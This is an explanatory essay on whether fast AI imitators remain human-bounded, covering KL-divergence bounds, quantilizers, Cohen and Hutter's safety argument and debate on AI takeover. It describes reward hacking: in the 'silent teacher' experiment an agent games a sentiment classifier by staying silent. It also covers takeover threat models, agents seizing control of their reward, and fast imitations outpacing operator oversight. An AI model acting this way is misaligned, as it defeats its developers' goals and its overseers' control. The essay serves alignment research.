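# Per-step and per-outcome bounds on AI systems that act like humans but run much faster

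## What it means for a fast AI system to be human-bounded

Imitation learning trains an AI system to choose the actions that a person would choose. Suppose a software company trains such a system on a competent programmer's work, and a reviewer who sees any line the system writes, along with everything before it, cannot tell whether the programmer or the system wrote it. The company then runs the system at 1,000 times the programmer's speed. If the programmer writes 50 lines per working day, or about 12,500 a year, the system writes about 12.5 million a year. That would take the programmer 1,000 years, so the year's output does not look human even though each line does.

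Whether a fast AI system counts as "human-bounded" depends on whether it is compared with a human on a single action, a whole sequence of actions, or the outcomes each has produced by some date. These comparisons are not equivalent when the system and the human work at different speeds, and people who argue about the safety of imitation do not always have the same one in mind.

### Imitation learning, policies and runs

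*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes imitation learning as learning to emulate an expert from demonstrations alone, with no score for how well the learner does. This suits tasks such as grasping an object, which is easy to demonstrate but hard to write a scoring rule for. The expert is called the *demonstrator*, and the system that copies the expert is called the *imitator*. In behaviour cloning, the simplest and most common method, the imitator learns to predict the demonstrator's action from what the demonstrator observed at the time.

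Both of them follow a *policy*, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything seen and done so far (the *history*). The rule uses probabilities because people are not perfectly consistent. The same programmer might continue the same half-finished function differently on two mornings. Each action is a *step*, which can be as small as a keystroke or as large as a block of code. The whole sequence of actions and observations is a *run* (a trajectory in technical papers), and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*.

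Large language models start out as imitators in this sense. A model that learns to predict the next word of human text learns a policy for writing, and its demonstrator is the very mixed group of people who wrote that text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual next step, in which developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that it earns a higher score, while penalizing it for moving away from the original. A finished coding agent is therefore not a pure imitator, and arguments about imitation apply to it only to the extent that the later training preserves the imitation.

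### Speed, length and copies

A policy defined this way does not specify how fast it runs, so running it on faster hardware does not change the probability of any action after a given history.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the fast case "speed superintelligence" in *Superintelligence* (2014). The wiki entry *Speed superintelligence* paraphrases his definition as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. He distinguishes it from quality superintelligence, which can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of one person's brain on a computer. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints a passage in which an emulation at 10,000 times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one at a million times human speed does a millennium of intellectual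 work in a working day.

Subjective time equals calendar time multiplied by the speedup factor, *k*. At *k* = 1,000, thirty calendar days equal 30,000 subjective days, or about 82 years, and one calendar year equals 1,000 subjective years. Bostrom's figures are about right by this formula, which gives 5.7 subjective years for a five-hour afternoon at 10,000 times human speed and 913 years for an eight-hour day at a million times.

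The speedup factor applies only to the AI's thinking, not to the world around it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, points out that speeding up an agent and its environment together doesn't change how they interact, so only their relative speed matters. An agent that runs faster than its surroundings has more time to think about each observation, but it gets fewer observations in the same amount of thinking time and has to wait for anything that doesn't speed up. Suppose that 1% of the programmer's working time goes to such things, like tests on physical equipment or replies from colleagues. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would then finish the job about 91 times faster.

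For text and code, speed depends largely on the hardware and the model's design. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) describes a test in which a single agent on a rack of Nvidia chips produced 848 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, up from 596 on the same rack about a month earlier. The fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* produces 939. A typist at 40 words a minute produces a little under one token per second, so these models already write roughly a thousand times faster. Output speed overstates the speedup in thinking, since a model may use many tokens on a thought that a person has without typing anything.

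Robots are a partial exception to the rule that a policy doesn't specify how fast it runs, because a robot's actions are movements and movements take time. A robot that imitates an operator learns the operator's pace along with the task, according to *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026). Training only on the fastest episodes in DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations, made the policy just 1.07 times faster, although those episodes ran at 1.5 times the pace of the whole collection. Engineers can change the speed separately. *SAIL* (2025) describes a system that runs imitated skills at up to 4 times the demonstrated speed in simulation and up to 3.2 times on real robots. The difficulties it lists include a shift in the states and actions that the robot encounters.

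The fast programmer also has a version of this problem. When a person thinks for an hour, the clock advances by an hour, but when the machine does the same amount of thinking at *k* = 1,000, the clock advances by only 3.6 seconds. If clock readings are part of the history, the machine soon has a history unlike any in its training data, and what "the programmer would do" then is partly a guess.

Speed is one lever that enlarges what a system produces without changing any single step. The length of the run and the number of copies are others. Each can supply the same 30,000 person-days of work:

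| Lever | Copies | Speedup factor | Calendar time | Longest unbroken line of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 1,000 | 30 days | 82 subjective years |
| Length | 1 | 1 | 82 years | 82 years |
| Copies | 1,000 | 1 | 30 days | 30 days |

The same amount of work can give different results depending on whether it is done by many copies or one faster mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner. Copies help when a task can be split into parts, but the copies then have to communicate. Groups bring diverse knowledge, although a single fast system could also try different approaches one after another. Hutter distinguishes copies from speed for a related reason. Adding individuals to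 a simulated society gives no individual more computing power, but the larger society may still make more inventions per unit of real time. A thousand copies working for a month therefore resemble a large firm, while one mind that experiences 82 years in a month has no familiar counterpart.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

To say that a machine acts almost as a human does, one needs a measure of "almost". The usual choice in this literature is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write M(a | h) for the probability that the machine takes action a after history h, and H(a | h) for the human's probability. Then

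KL(M ‖ H) = Σ M(a | h) · ln [ M(a | h) / H(a | h) ],

where the sum runs over the possible actions. In words: for each action, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the machine is to choose it than the human, and average these logarithms over the machine's own choices. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Say the programmer has just finished a function, and either writes a test for it (probability 0.9) or moves on without one (0.1). The machine writes the test with probability 0.8 and moves on with probability 0.2. The divergence is

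0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.094 + 0.139 ≈ 0.044 nats.

The divergence would be zero only if the two policies agreed exactly. The order matters, since swapping machine and human gives 0.037. If the machine gives any positive probability to an action that the human never takes, the divergence is infinite. Cohen and colleagues consider this an advantage for safety, because an outcome that is impossible under the trusted policy stays impossible under every policy at a finite divergence from it.

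They also interpret the KL divergence as a measure of evidence for an observer who watches the actions without knowing whether the machine or the human is choosing them. If the machine is, the divergence is how much evidence of that the observer can expect to gain. One decision about one test reveals almost nothing, but a hundred independent decisions of the same kind provide 4.4 nats, enough to turn even odds into roughly 85 to 1.

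That multiplication by a hundred relies on the fact that KL divergences add up over a run. The divergence between the machine's and the human's distributions over whole runs equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the histories the machine produces. The environment adds nothing to the divergence as long as it responds to an action the same way whoever took it, because its probabilities then appear in both distributions and cancel.

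### Three places to put the bound

A *per-step bound* limits the divergence at each single action. For some small number ε,

KL(M(· | h) ‖ H(· | h)) ≤ ε after every history h.

Requiring the bound to hold for "every history" is a strong condition. Training data contain only histories that people have had. No person has been in the three-hundredth year of a project, so nobody can check the bound for a machine in its three-hundredth subjective year by looking up what people did.

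A *whole-run bound* limits the divergence between distributions over entire runs. If M_T and H_T are the machine's and the human's distributions over runs of T steps, then

KL(M_T ‖ H_T) ≤ δ.

This means that if the machine is certain to cause an event within T steps, the human would have caused it within T steps with probability at least e^(−δ). At δ = 10 nats, this minimum is about 1 in 22,000.

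Because per-step bounds add, a bound of ε per step guarantees a bound of T times ε over a run of T steps, and a faster system takes more steps in the same time. If the bound is one millionth of a nat per line of code, the total over the programmer's 12,500 lines is at most 0.0125 nats, so anything the machine is certain to do in that many lines has at least a 98.7% chance under the human. Over the 12.5 million lines that the machine writes in the same calendar year, the total can reach 12.5 nats. The machine could then be certain to do something that the human would do in only one run out of about 270,000. The whole-run bound is a thousand times looser in nats, even though the quality of each line is the same. This is the worst case, and how close real systems come to it is a separate question.

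A *per-outcome bound* concerns what has happened by a date. Let B be some outcome, let *t* be a calendar date, and let *n* be the number of steps that the human takes by then. The machine takes *k* times *n*. The bound is

P_M(B within *kn* steps) ≤ g( P_H(B within *n* steps) ),

where g sets the tolerance. With g(p) = 2p, for instance, the machine may be at most twice as likely as the human to have brought about B by that date.

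A machine that imitates a programmer perfectly can still be much more likely to reach a rare result by a given date. Suppose the machine's policy is identical to the programmer's, so that ε and δ are both zero and the per-step and whole-run bounds hold as tightly as possible. Suppose also that each year of work gives the programmer a 0.1% chance of finding some rare result, such as a way to break a widely used cipher. If the machine does a thousand years of work in one calendar year, its chance of finding the result that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, which is more than 600 times the programmer's. This calculation assumes a constant yearly chance, though real research can build on itself or stall. Conversely, a machine that types gibberish differs from the programmer at every line but won't break a cipher at any speed.

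These bounds require a *comparison human*, someone to compare the system with. A whole-run bound over 12.5 million lines of code compares it with a programmer who works for a thousand years, and no such person exists. The comparison human could be a hypothetical programmer who lives that long, a real programmer with one year, or a firm of a thousand programmers with one year each. This choice alone can determine whether the system counts as human-bounded, since 12.5 million lines in a year is an ordinary amount of code for the firm.

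### Theorems count steps, people count days

Formal results on imitation measure time in steps. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves an upper bound on the KL divergence between imitator and demonstrator over the first t timesteps. It also bounds the probability of any bad event within t timesteps, in terms of that event's probability when the demonstrator acts throughout. In both theorems, the imitator and the demonstrator take the same number of steps. Foster and colleagues also compare the total reward of expert and learner over the same horizon.

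The theorems in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* apply regardless of how long a timestep lasts. In the paper's toy example, an imitator takes over client relations at a travel agency and passes on clients' restaurant preferences for 32,768 timesteps. This would take about 90 years if a timestep were one night, but about 55 minutes if it were a tenth of a second.

People who worry about AI mostly care about what a system will have done by a given date, and whether anyone will have had time to react. Applying a theorem about steps to a date requires factoring in the machine's speed, which gives the human in the comparison the extra steps too. At a thousand times human speed, a guarantee covering thirty days compares the machine with a person who has had 82 years. The theorem remains true, but it does not limit the machine to what a person could do in thirty days.

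Hutter raises the same difficulty about intelligence. He asks whether the faster of two algorithms with identical input and output behaviour is more intelligent, and concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. The two algorithms are the same under a per-step bound, but under a per-outcome bound they can differ as much as the programmer and the machine with its 12.5 million lines. Some advocates of imitation count on this difference. The forum post *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* proposes running a faithful simulation of a human faster as technology advances, to obtain an "effectively superhuman alignment researcher" whom people could still trust. Both the hoped-for benefit and the worry arise because the system achieves more by a given date while its steps stay the same.

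There are roughly three views of what makes a fast AI system human-bounded. One is that acting like a human at each step is enough, since a machine that did what no human would do would be a poor imitation. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in this spirit, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Another view is that the bound has to cover the whole run, because divergences too small to notice at any one step can sum to a large total. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL divergence instead of divergence per token. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter co-wrote both papers, but the first concerns pure imitators and the second concerns systems that reinforcement learning has pulled away from imitation. A more sceptical view is that a greatly accelerated human is no longer human-bounded,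 however faithful the steps and the runs, because it brings about more by a given date than people could. The first two views differ largely over whether small departures from human behaviour add up over a long run. The sceptical view would hold even without such departures, provided that enough human-level steps can reach results that no human reaches.

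## The view that acting like a human at each step is enough

Reinforcement learning rewards an AI agent for results, so the agent learns better ways to get them, including ways no person would use. An imitator improves only by becoming more like the person it copies, so some researchers consider imitation safe. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states that an agent should be aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, if it imitates aligned human behaviour well enough. Cohen and Hutter have since developed this idea into an explicit argument, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025.

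### Cohen and Hutter's argument

The argument concerns one kind of catastrophe. An advanced imitator gains total control over humanity, leaving everyone defenceless, and then causes or allows human extinction. Cohen and Hutter think this very unlikely, for the following reasons:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that gained total control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
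4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

Training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from a human, so in their words "powerful forces of optimization are seeking a target that is fundamentally existentially safe". They conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must justify every step in the story of how training fails. Most of the paper rebuts six such stories, most of which involve a subprogram that takes control of the imitator to pursue its own goals.

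Cohen and Hutter would restrict the spread of long-term planning agents that developers train to be as competent as possible. They advise regulators that systems that imitate humans may safely be treated differently. Today's leading language models would not qualify, because Cohen and colleagues count them all as reinforcement learning agents.

The paper does not discuss how fast an imitator runs. This omission hardly matters at human speed, because a person has almost no chance of taking over the world in a working lifetime, and a faithful imitator that takes the same number of steps has almost no chance either. Cohen and colleagues made this inference precise in their theorems on online imitation.

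It is less clear what counts as a poor imitation when a system runs much faster than a human. If an exact copy of a person gained control of the world after a thousand subjective years, that would not show it was a poor imitation, because nobody knows what the person would have done with a thousand years.

It helps to write the risk as a product:

P(control and extinction) = P(control) × P(extinction | control).

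Premise 1 is a reason to think the first factor is small, and premise 2 is a reason to think the second is. Suppose, for illustration, that an imitator at human speed has a one in a billion chance of gaining control, and that one in a thousand imitators that gained control would accept extinction. The product is one in a trillion. If speed raised the chance of control to one in two and changed nothing else, the product would be one in 2,000.

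### Whether anyone could take control

Whether speed undermines premise 1 depends on why no human has ever controlled humanity. When Vasco Grilo shared Cohen and Hutter's manuscript on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, Matthew Barnett replied that people have obviously lacked the ability, not the desire. He argued that we therefore have "zero data" on what people would do if they suddenly had the ability. Barnett still agrees that imitation is probably safe, but only because imitators seem unlikely to become powerful enough, and he doesn't think weakness is a sound guarantee of safety in the long run.

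Cohen and Hutter do appeal to a lack of ability at one point. They argue that an imitator of someone writing a story about a superintelligence would not produce a working plan for taking over the real world, because humans cannot generate such plans. They do not consider what a human could generate in a thousand years.

History might seem to cover that case too. Suppose people have lived a trillion adult years in total without a single takeover. If every year of a person's thought and effort carried the same small chance of a takeover, that chance would probably be below three in a trillion. The risk over a thousand subjective years would then be at most about three in a billion, which is still negligible.

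This calculation treats one mind's thousand years as a thousand unconnected years from different lives, although a single mind could build on everything it had learned. It also ignores the fact that everyone in the historical record had rivals who thought about as fast as they did. A machine at 1,000 times human speed would have almost three subjective years to consider each day's moves by its human opponents. No ruler or general has had that advantage, so history offers little evidence of how much it would help.

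Some researchers have treated imitation as a limit on ability, and even as a drawback for that reason. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. The paper favors models that predict what humans would do in hypothetical circumstances, but says that these too cannot have capabilities that no conceivable human could have. A programmer with a thousand years of experience is conceivable, so this may be a very loose limit for a fast system. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* likewise says that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, but adds that when imitators do outperform humans, it is typically because they carry out human sequences of actions faster and more reliably.

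*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that imitation does not keep a system at human level. Developers train models on almost all sources of written text, not on one person's actions, so a model can plan with more knowledge than any individual has. It can also use tools, such as the specialized search that helped AlphaGo play Go, and carry out its plans faster than a person could. The paper adds that self-replication alone may let an imitator surpass human capabilities. Broad knowledge and tools would weaken premise 1 even at human speed.

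### Whether anyone would want extinction

Premise 2 looks stronger, because whether someone wants humanity to survive does not obviously depend on how fast they think. In the forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's manuscript, Grilo pointed out that a person who accepted human extinction would also be accepting their own death and those of their family and friends. People also seek power partly to win praise, and extinction would leave nobody to praise them. Barnett was also "pretty confident" of the premise, but noted that it extrapolates to a situation nobody has experienced.

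Since "very few" still leaves some people, it matters whom the system imitates. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, called the argument extremely naive for this reason, citing radical environmentalists who call for voluntary extinction and religious extremists who call for the death of all non-believers. Grilo answered that such groups will not train the most powerful models, which already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that most people who argue for a smaller population would not kill anyone to achieve it. This answer addresses extremists who build their own imitators, but it only partly addresses models that learn from almost everyone's writing, including that of extremists.

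The premise also covers only extinction, and a person who would never wipe out humanity might still be glad to rule it. Barnett expects that some people would subjugate everyone else if they had near-omnipotent abilities. Grilo thinks most people lose interest in more power well before that point: someone who received $10 million would rather put it into index funds than take risks to turn it into $10 trillion, and a good imitator would share that attitude. Barnett replied that many people would want the $10 trillion, even without others' broad consent, if they could obtain and spend it, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% did. Neither offered survey data, but even if only 1% of people would seize such power, human-like motives would protect against extinction much better than against domination.

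Grilo also argued that humans usually acquire power gradually, so a good imitator would avoid acquiring it suddenly. Barnett answered that the gradual pace reflects people's abilities rather than their wishes. Speed adds another difficulty, because "gradually" could refer to subjective time or to calendar time. A 40-year rise from a first job to the head of a large company would take about two weeks at 1,000 times human speed, if the imitator never had to wait for other people's decisions. The rise would happen at a normal human pace in the imitator's subjective time, but everyone else would see a sudden takeover.

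Grilo's better reply to the worry about speed is that there would be many imitators and innovations tend to spread, so no single system would easily overtake the rest. If its rivals run equally fast, an ambitious imitator faces the kind of competition that ambitious people have always faced. This competition protects the machines from one another, but whether it also protects humans depends on whether some of the fast machines are working for them.

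### Fast copies under human control

In a 2019 post on an AI alignment forum, six years before the paper appeared in *AI Magazine*, Cohen made a case for imitation in which speed was central. Cohen asked whether imitations of people could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. The training data would come from a group of people in a house with a computer. The computer would show them images, videos and other files, and they would respond by typing. Their keystrokes would be the actions, and whatever they saw between keystrokes would be the observations. Developers would then search for the policy that best explained the data and freeze it once they were satisfied.

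Such imitations would be useful because they could run much faster than a human thinks and there could be very many of them. They would be safe because they would behave like the people in the house, who would ideally be happy and earnestly try to follow instructions. Cohen's examples of their work included writing code, monitoring computers and people, hacking, making money and managing other imitations. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* also relies on speed, to keep a simulated human from immediately falling behind ever-larger language models.

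Cohen did not know how many imitations the plan needed, but was "pretty sure" that 7 billion would be enough. That would allow one imitation to monitor each person alive, with some leeway, since one imitation might be able to watch ten people. Cohen thought further discussion might show that 1,000 would be enough, or even ten if they could earn enough to pay for rapid growth in their numbers. If these figures assume imitations working at human speed, faster ones would reduce the number needed. For example, 7 million imitations at 1,000 times human speed could do as much thinking as 7 billion people.

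One commenter asked why 7 billion imitations that could together take over the world would not themselves be a potential catastrophe if their values were inhuman. Cohen replied that people could control them, because whoever supplies an imitation's observations has "an arsenal of carrots and sticks", total surveillance requires nothing extra, and keeping the imitations happy takes only a little computation. Cohen argued that someone in power can keep merely human-level minds in check, and that societies have historically maintained power structures over vast numbers of people. The commenter doubted that anyone had found a very robust way of doing so, and worried that holding such power would corrupt the values of the real humans. Cohen acknowledged that the imitations might be conscious and experience their situation as imprisonment, but hoped that careful design of the training data could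 avoid this.

Unlike the later defence, this one relies on the imitations' operators to stay in charge. In 2019 Cohen expected a large enough number of imitations to be capable of taking over the world. Premise 1 of the later argument, that no human has ever gained total control, is no reassurance about a workforce whose designer expects it to have that capability.

Speed also makes the operators' job harder. The rulers in Cohen's historical comparison governed people who thought as fast as they did. If an imitation runs at 1,000 times human speed, it will have done 8,000 hours of work, or about four working years, by the time an operator checks on it at the end of an eight-hour day. As the commenter noted, even the people who provide the training data could not see everything that a much faster imitation sees. But operators would have powers that no ruler ever had. They could pause an imitation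 while they read its work, and they could decide everything it observes. Frequent pauses would make control more plausible, but they would also sacrifice much of the speed that made the plan attractive.

### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture, an AI safety company that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022, also wanted to make AI safe by making it human-like, but in its reasoning as well as its actions. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed building systems whose limits people could know in advance. The imitators that Cohen and Hutter discuss may produce human-like actions by any internal process, whereas a cognitive emulation would also reason like a human, and so be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

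Whatever its underlying software, the system would reproduce human thought processes at the level of reasoning, without simulating neurons. Its builders would minimize what Conjecture called "Magic", computation that works without anyone knowing why, and would track where it remained. Conjecture hoped that understanding the parts would let builders predict what the whole could do and keep it within a human range. A brain emulation, by contrast, would be a black box that people trusted only because they trusted the copying process.

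Under Conjecture's test for such systems, one should be able to swap the humans in any arrangement for emulations without drastically changing how the arrangement behaves. The company reasoned that laws and institutions are built on tacit assumptions about human capabilities, and work badly for anything that exceeds those capabilities. The swap test is stricter than a per-step bound. If a stock exchange replaced its traders with emulations 1,000 times faster, the market would behave very differently even if every trade were one a human would have made. To pass, an emulation would need either a speed limit or surroundings that slowed it down. The proposal sets no speed limit, and Conjecture hoped that emulations would vastly accelerate alignment research.

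Conjecture denies, in a footnote to its proposal, that humans are inherently aligned or that their cognition would withstand something like 100,000 years of self-improvement. It sees an advantage in human-like systems because people know from experience which conditions human thinking works tolerably well in, though those conditions do not include centuries of subjective time. One reader disputed even this starting point, arguing that people do not know how to build safe organizations out of ordinary humans, and cited the race among AI companies as evidence.

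The project later became more commercial. In *Conjecture: 2 Years*, Leahy (2024) announced that the company was "all in" on the approach and working with its first enterprise customers. Its engineers were breaking cognitive tasks into simple blocks, which hybrids of language models and ordinary software would perform "with perfect accuracy", and combining the blocks to do more complex work. A system that could do a task once could then repeat it any number of times without fault. Conjecture's product page describes reliable automation of business workflows, with language models trained for specific tasks and used sparingly. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, in March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture chapter was ending and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligent AI.

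Conjecture withheld most technical details in 2023 because other developers were racing to build powerful AI. Neither the proposal nor Leahy's announcement reports an experiment on whether a system stayed within human limits, so the approach is still a design idea with no published evidence that it works at any speed.

### What the view must show to cover accelerated systems

If a system runs at 1,000 times human speed, the first premise of Cohen and Hutter's argument has to become that no human would gain total control even with a thousand times as long to think as everyone else. History cannot support this premise directly, but it does give some support at small speedups, because people already differ in how quickly they work, and some have had large staffs to think for them, yet none has taken over the world. A developer could therefore keep the original argument by keeping the speedup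 small, but would lose most of the usefulness that Cohen hoped for in 2019.

Without a premise about ability, the argument rests on disposition alone. Advocates would have to show that the imitator keeps its human attitude to extinction through centuries of subjective time, in situations that no training data cover, and no matter whom it imitates. They would also have to extend the premise from extinction to seizing control, where Barnett's doubts about human motives have more force.

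Or they could follow Cohen's earlier approach and show that people can keep power over minds much faster than their own. That would take evidence about monitoring, computer security and operators' willingness to pause a profitable system, and the system's likeness to a human at each step doesn't provide that evidence.

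## The view that the whole run must be bounded, not each action

A perfect imitator does no better per step than the person it copies, so developers usually optimize it for higher scores. This makes some actions more likely than they were for the human. On the whole-run view, developers have to limit the total of these changes over the whole run, because a limit on each step alone can leave the total almost unbounded. Most of the support for this view comes from work on systems optimized for a score while kept close to human behaviour, so it is less clear what follows for a system that only imitates.

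### Choosing from the best human options

The simplest such system is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015. Taylor was concerned about agents that maximize a goal their operators have specified incompletely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the options that a person might choose by their score on the goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, places the method on a scale between imitation and optimization. At *q* = 1 the system copies the person, and as *q* approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring option that the person might choose.

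The safety property takes only a few lines to derive. Let D(a) be the probability that the person chooses option a. The options in the best fraction have a total probability of *q* under the person, so the quantilizer divides each by *q* to make them sum to one:

Q(a) = D(a) / q if a is in the best fraction, and 0 otherwise.

No option can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is for the person. The same limit holds for any group of options, such as all those that would crash the market. If the person has a one in a million chance of choosing such an option, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has at most a one in 100,000 chance, however highly those options score. As MIRI points out, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is also at most ten times that of the behaviour it starts from. Nobody has to know in advance which options are harmful, only that people rarely choose them.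 The KL divergence of the quantilizer from the person is at most ln(1/*q*) nats, or 2.3 nats at *q* = 0.1.

All of this applies to a single choice, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated settings. Suppose that a harm requires ten particular choices in a row, and that the person would make all ten with probability 10⁻¹². A quantilizer that chooses once, among complete ten-step plans, causes the harm with probability at most 10⁻¹¹. If it chooses afresh at each step, each of the ten choices can become ten times as likely, and the limit rises to 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻², or 1%. The system can reach this limit if the person makes each harmful choice about 6.3% of the time and that choice always scores in the top tenth. The quantilizer then makes each harmful choice about 63% of the time, and all ten about 1% of the time (0.63¹⁰). If the harm required twelve choices,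 with the same starting probability of 10⁻¹², the limit would reach 100% and rule nothing out.

A developer could compensate by discarding less at each step. To keep the total factor at ten over the 12,500 lines that a programmer writes in a year, *q* would have to be about 0.99982 per line. The system could then reject only the worst 0.018% of candidates for each line. At that setting, a system running at 1,000 times human speed would reach a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in one calendar year.

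Choosing a whole plan at the start avoids the compounding. But a plan for a long task has to cover every situation that might arise, so each "option" is an entire policy, which is how Carey treats tasks with many steps. Carey tested the idea on three simple simulated tasks by ranking recorded human attempts and training a network to imitate only the best ones. One task was a pinball game in which a player can score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better at what the designer wanted than reinforcement learning agents that maximized the stated score. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat a plain imitator at controlling a simulated hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks.

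Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilizers to repeated decisions by another route. In Kosoy's version, an unknown harm attaches to the states that a system passes through, and all that the developer knows is that the person incurs at most one unit of it on average. The system should then maximize

expected reward − η · max over states s of [ Z_M(s) / Z_H(s) ],

where Z_M(s) and Z_H(s) are the shares of time that the machine and the human spend in state s, with later steps counting for less, and η sets how heavily the harm weighs. The largest ratio plays the part of 1/*q*. It compares shares of time instead of multiplying a factor for each step, so it need not grow with the number of decisions. Nor does the system have to fix a whole plan in advance: if the weight of later steps falls by a constant factor, some optimal policy looks only at the current state, and Kosoy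 gives an efficient algorithm for finding it. In exchange, the developer must know how the environment works and how often the human visits each state. The harm must also add up state by state. A harm that arises from a sequence of individually innocent states fits the formula only if each state includes a record of how the system got there.

### When the human is only a learned model

Quantilizers need the human's actual probabilities, but developers have only a model trained on samples of human behaviour. Carey lists this as one reason a quantilizer may fall short of its guarantee in practice. Cohen and colleagues show that the problem is worse than ordinary approximation error because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality. Two policies can each be arbitrarily close to the same learned model even when the KL divergence between them is infinite.

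Suppose that a programmer never deletes the company's backups, and that the learned model gives deletion a one in a million chance. The divergence of the programmer from the model is then about a millionth of a nat. Training minimizes divergence in this direction, which penalizes a model heavily for missing things that people do and hardly at all for adding a few that they never do. A system that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the programmer. Its one in a million chance of deleting the backups may be tolerable, but a system that always deletes them diverges from the model by only 13.8 nats, so a developer who allows 14 nats of divergence also allows that system.

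The paper's main theorem gives a reason to expect such stray probabilities to be common in new situations, even with an ideal learner. The ideal learner uses Solomonoff induction, a standard idealization of learning that no computer can run exactly. It considers every program that could be producing the human's actions, gives shorter programs more weight at the start, and shifts weight towards those that predict the data well. For any program that has predicted the human well so far, there is a second program that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts a policy that earns close to the highest possible score. The second program needs some number of extra bits, Δ, to describe the event, the scoring rule and the target score, plus a small constant for the search. The learner therefore gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of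 the first.

Until the event happens, no data can lower that ratio, because the two programs make the same predictions until then. When it happens, the learner therefore still assigns the high-scoring policy a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). A system that adopts this policy then diverges from the learned model by at most Δ · ln 2 nats over the rest of the run, however long the run is. If the extra description took 30 bits, the total divergence would be at most about 21 nats.

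This holds even if the demonstrators would never have behaved that way, because the system can imitate them faithfully, using none of its allowance, until something new happens. More training data helps only by using up simple novelties, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing descriptions of the simplest new thing that happened to you last month and the simplest new thing in your second month of life. Similarly, self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite their developers' enormous datasets.

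A faster system reaches such events sooner. In the proof about simple novelties, the event is simply reaching a particular step number. A programmer who writes 12,500 lines a year would take 800 years to reach line ten million, and a machine working 1,000 times as fast would take less than ten months.

The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the allowance, but not that ordinary training would find it. The result is alarming only where very high scores go with bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue that they often do, for instance when an agent could secure its reward permanently by taking control of how people assign it. They reject replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any outcome, because a cap of 0.01 on that distance would allow a system a 1% chance of doing something no human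 would ever do. This would be true even if the developer had a perfect copy of the human to compare it with.

### The silent teacher

To test the idea on a real language model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written chat. Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B base model played the student and also served as the learned model of human behaviour that the agent had to stay close to. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each of the student's replies was. Each chat ended at 256 tokens. Over the whole chat, the agent could diverge from Mixtral by 10 nats in some training runs and 20 in others, and it learned how much of the remaining allowance to use on each token.

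Developers usually apply a fixed penalty per token instead. The researchers tried this first and could not find a setting that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything.

The agents learned to say nothing. If the teacher's message is empty, the student's reply is usually empty too, and the classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5. The 20-nat agent used most of its nats in the first few messages, after which staying silent used very few. It also stopped leaving blank lines between messages, which made room for more replies and so more reward. The 10-nat agent had too few nats to make either change in full, but it used almost all of them to move towards silence and had moderate success. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of chats, it chose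 Mixtral's own teacher over the 20-nat agent in 89% of cases and over the 10-nat agent in 85%.

If the agent were within 10 nats of real conversations, anything it did reliably would have to occur in at least one real conversation in 22,000. The researchers find it implausible that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly respond with silence to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the agent was more than 10 nats from real people but within 10 nats of the model of them.

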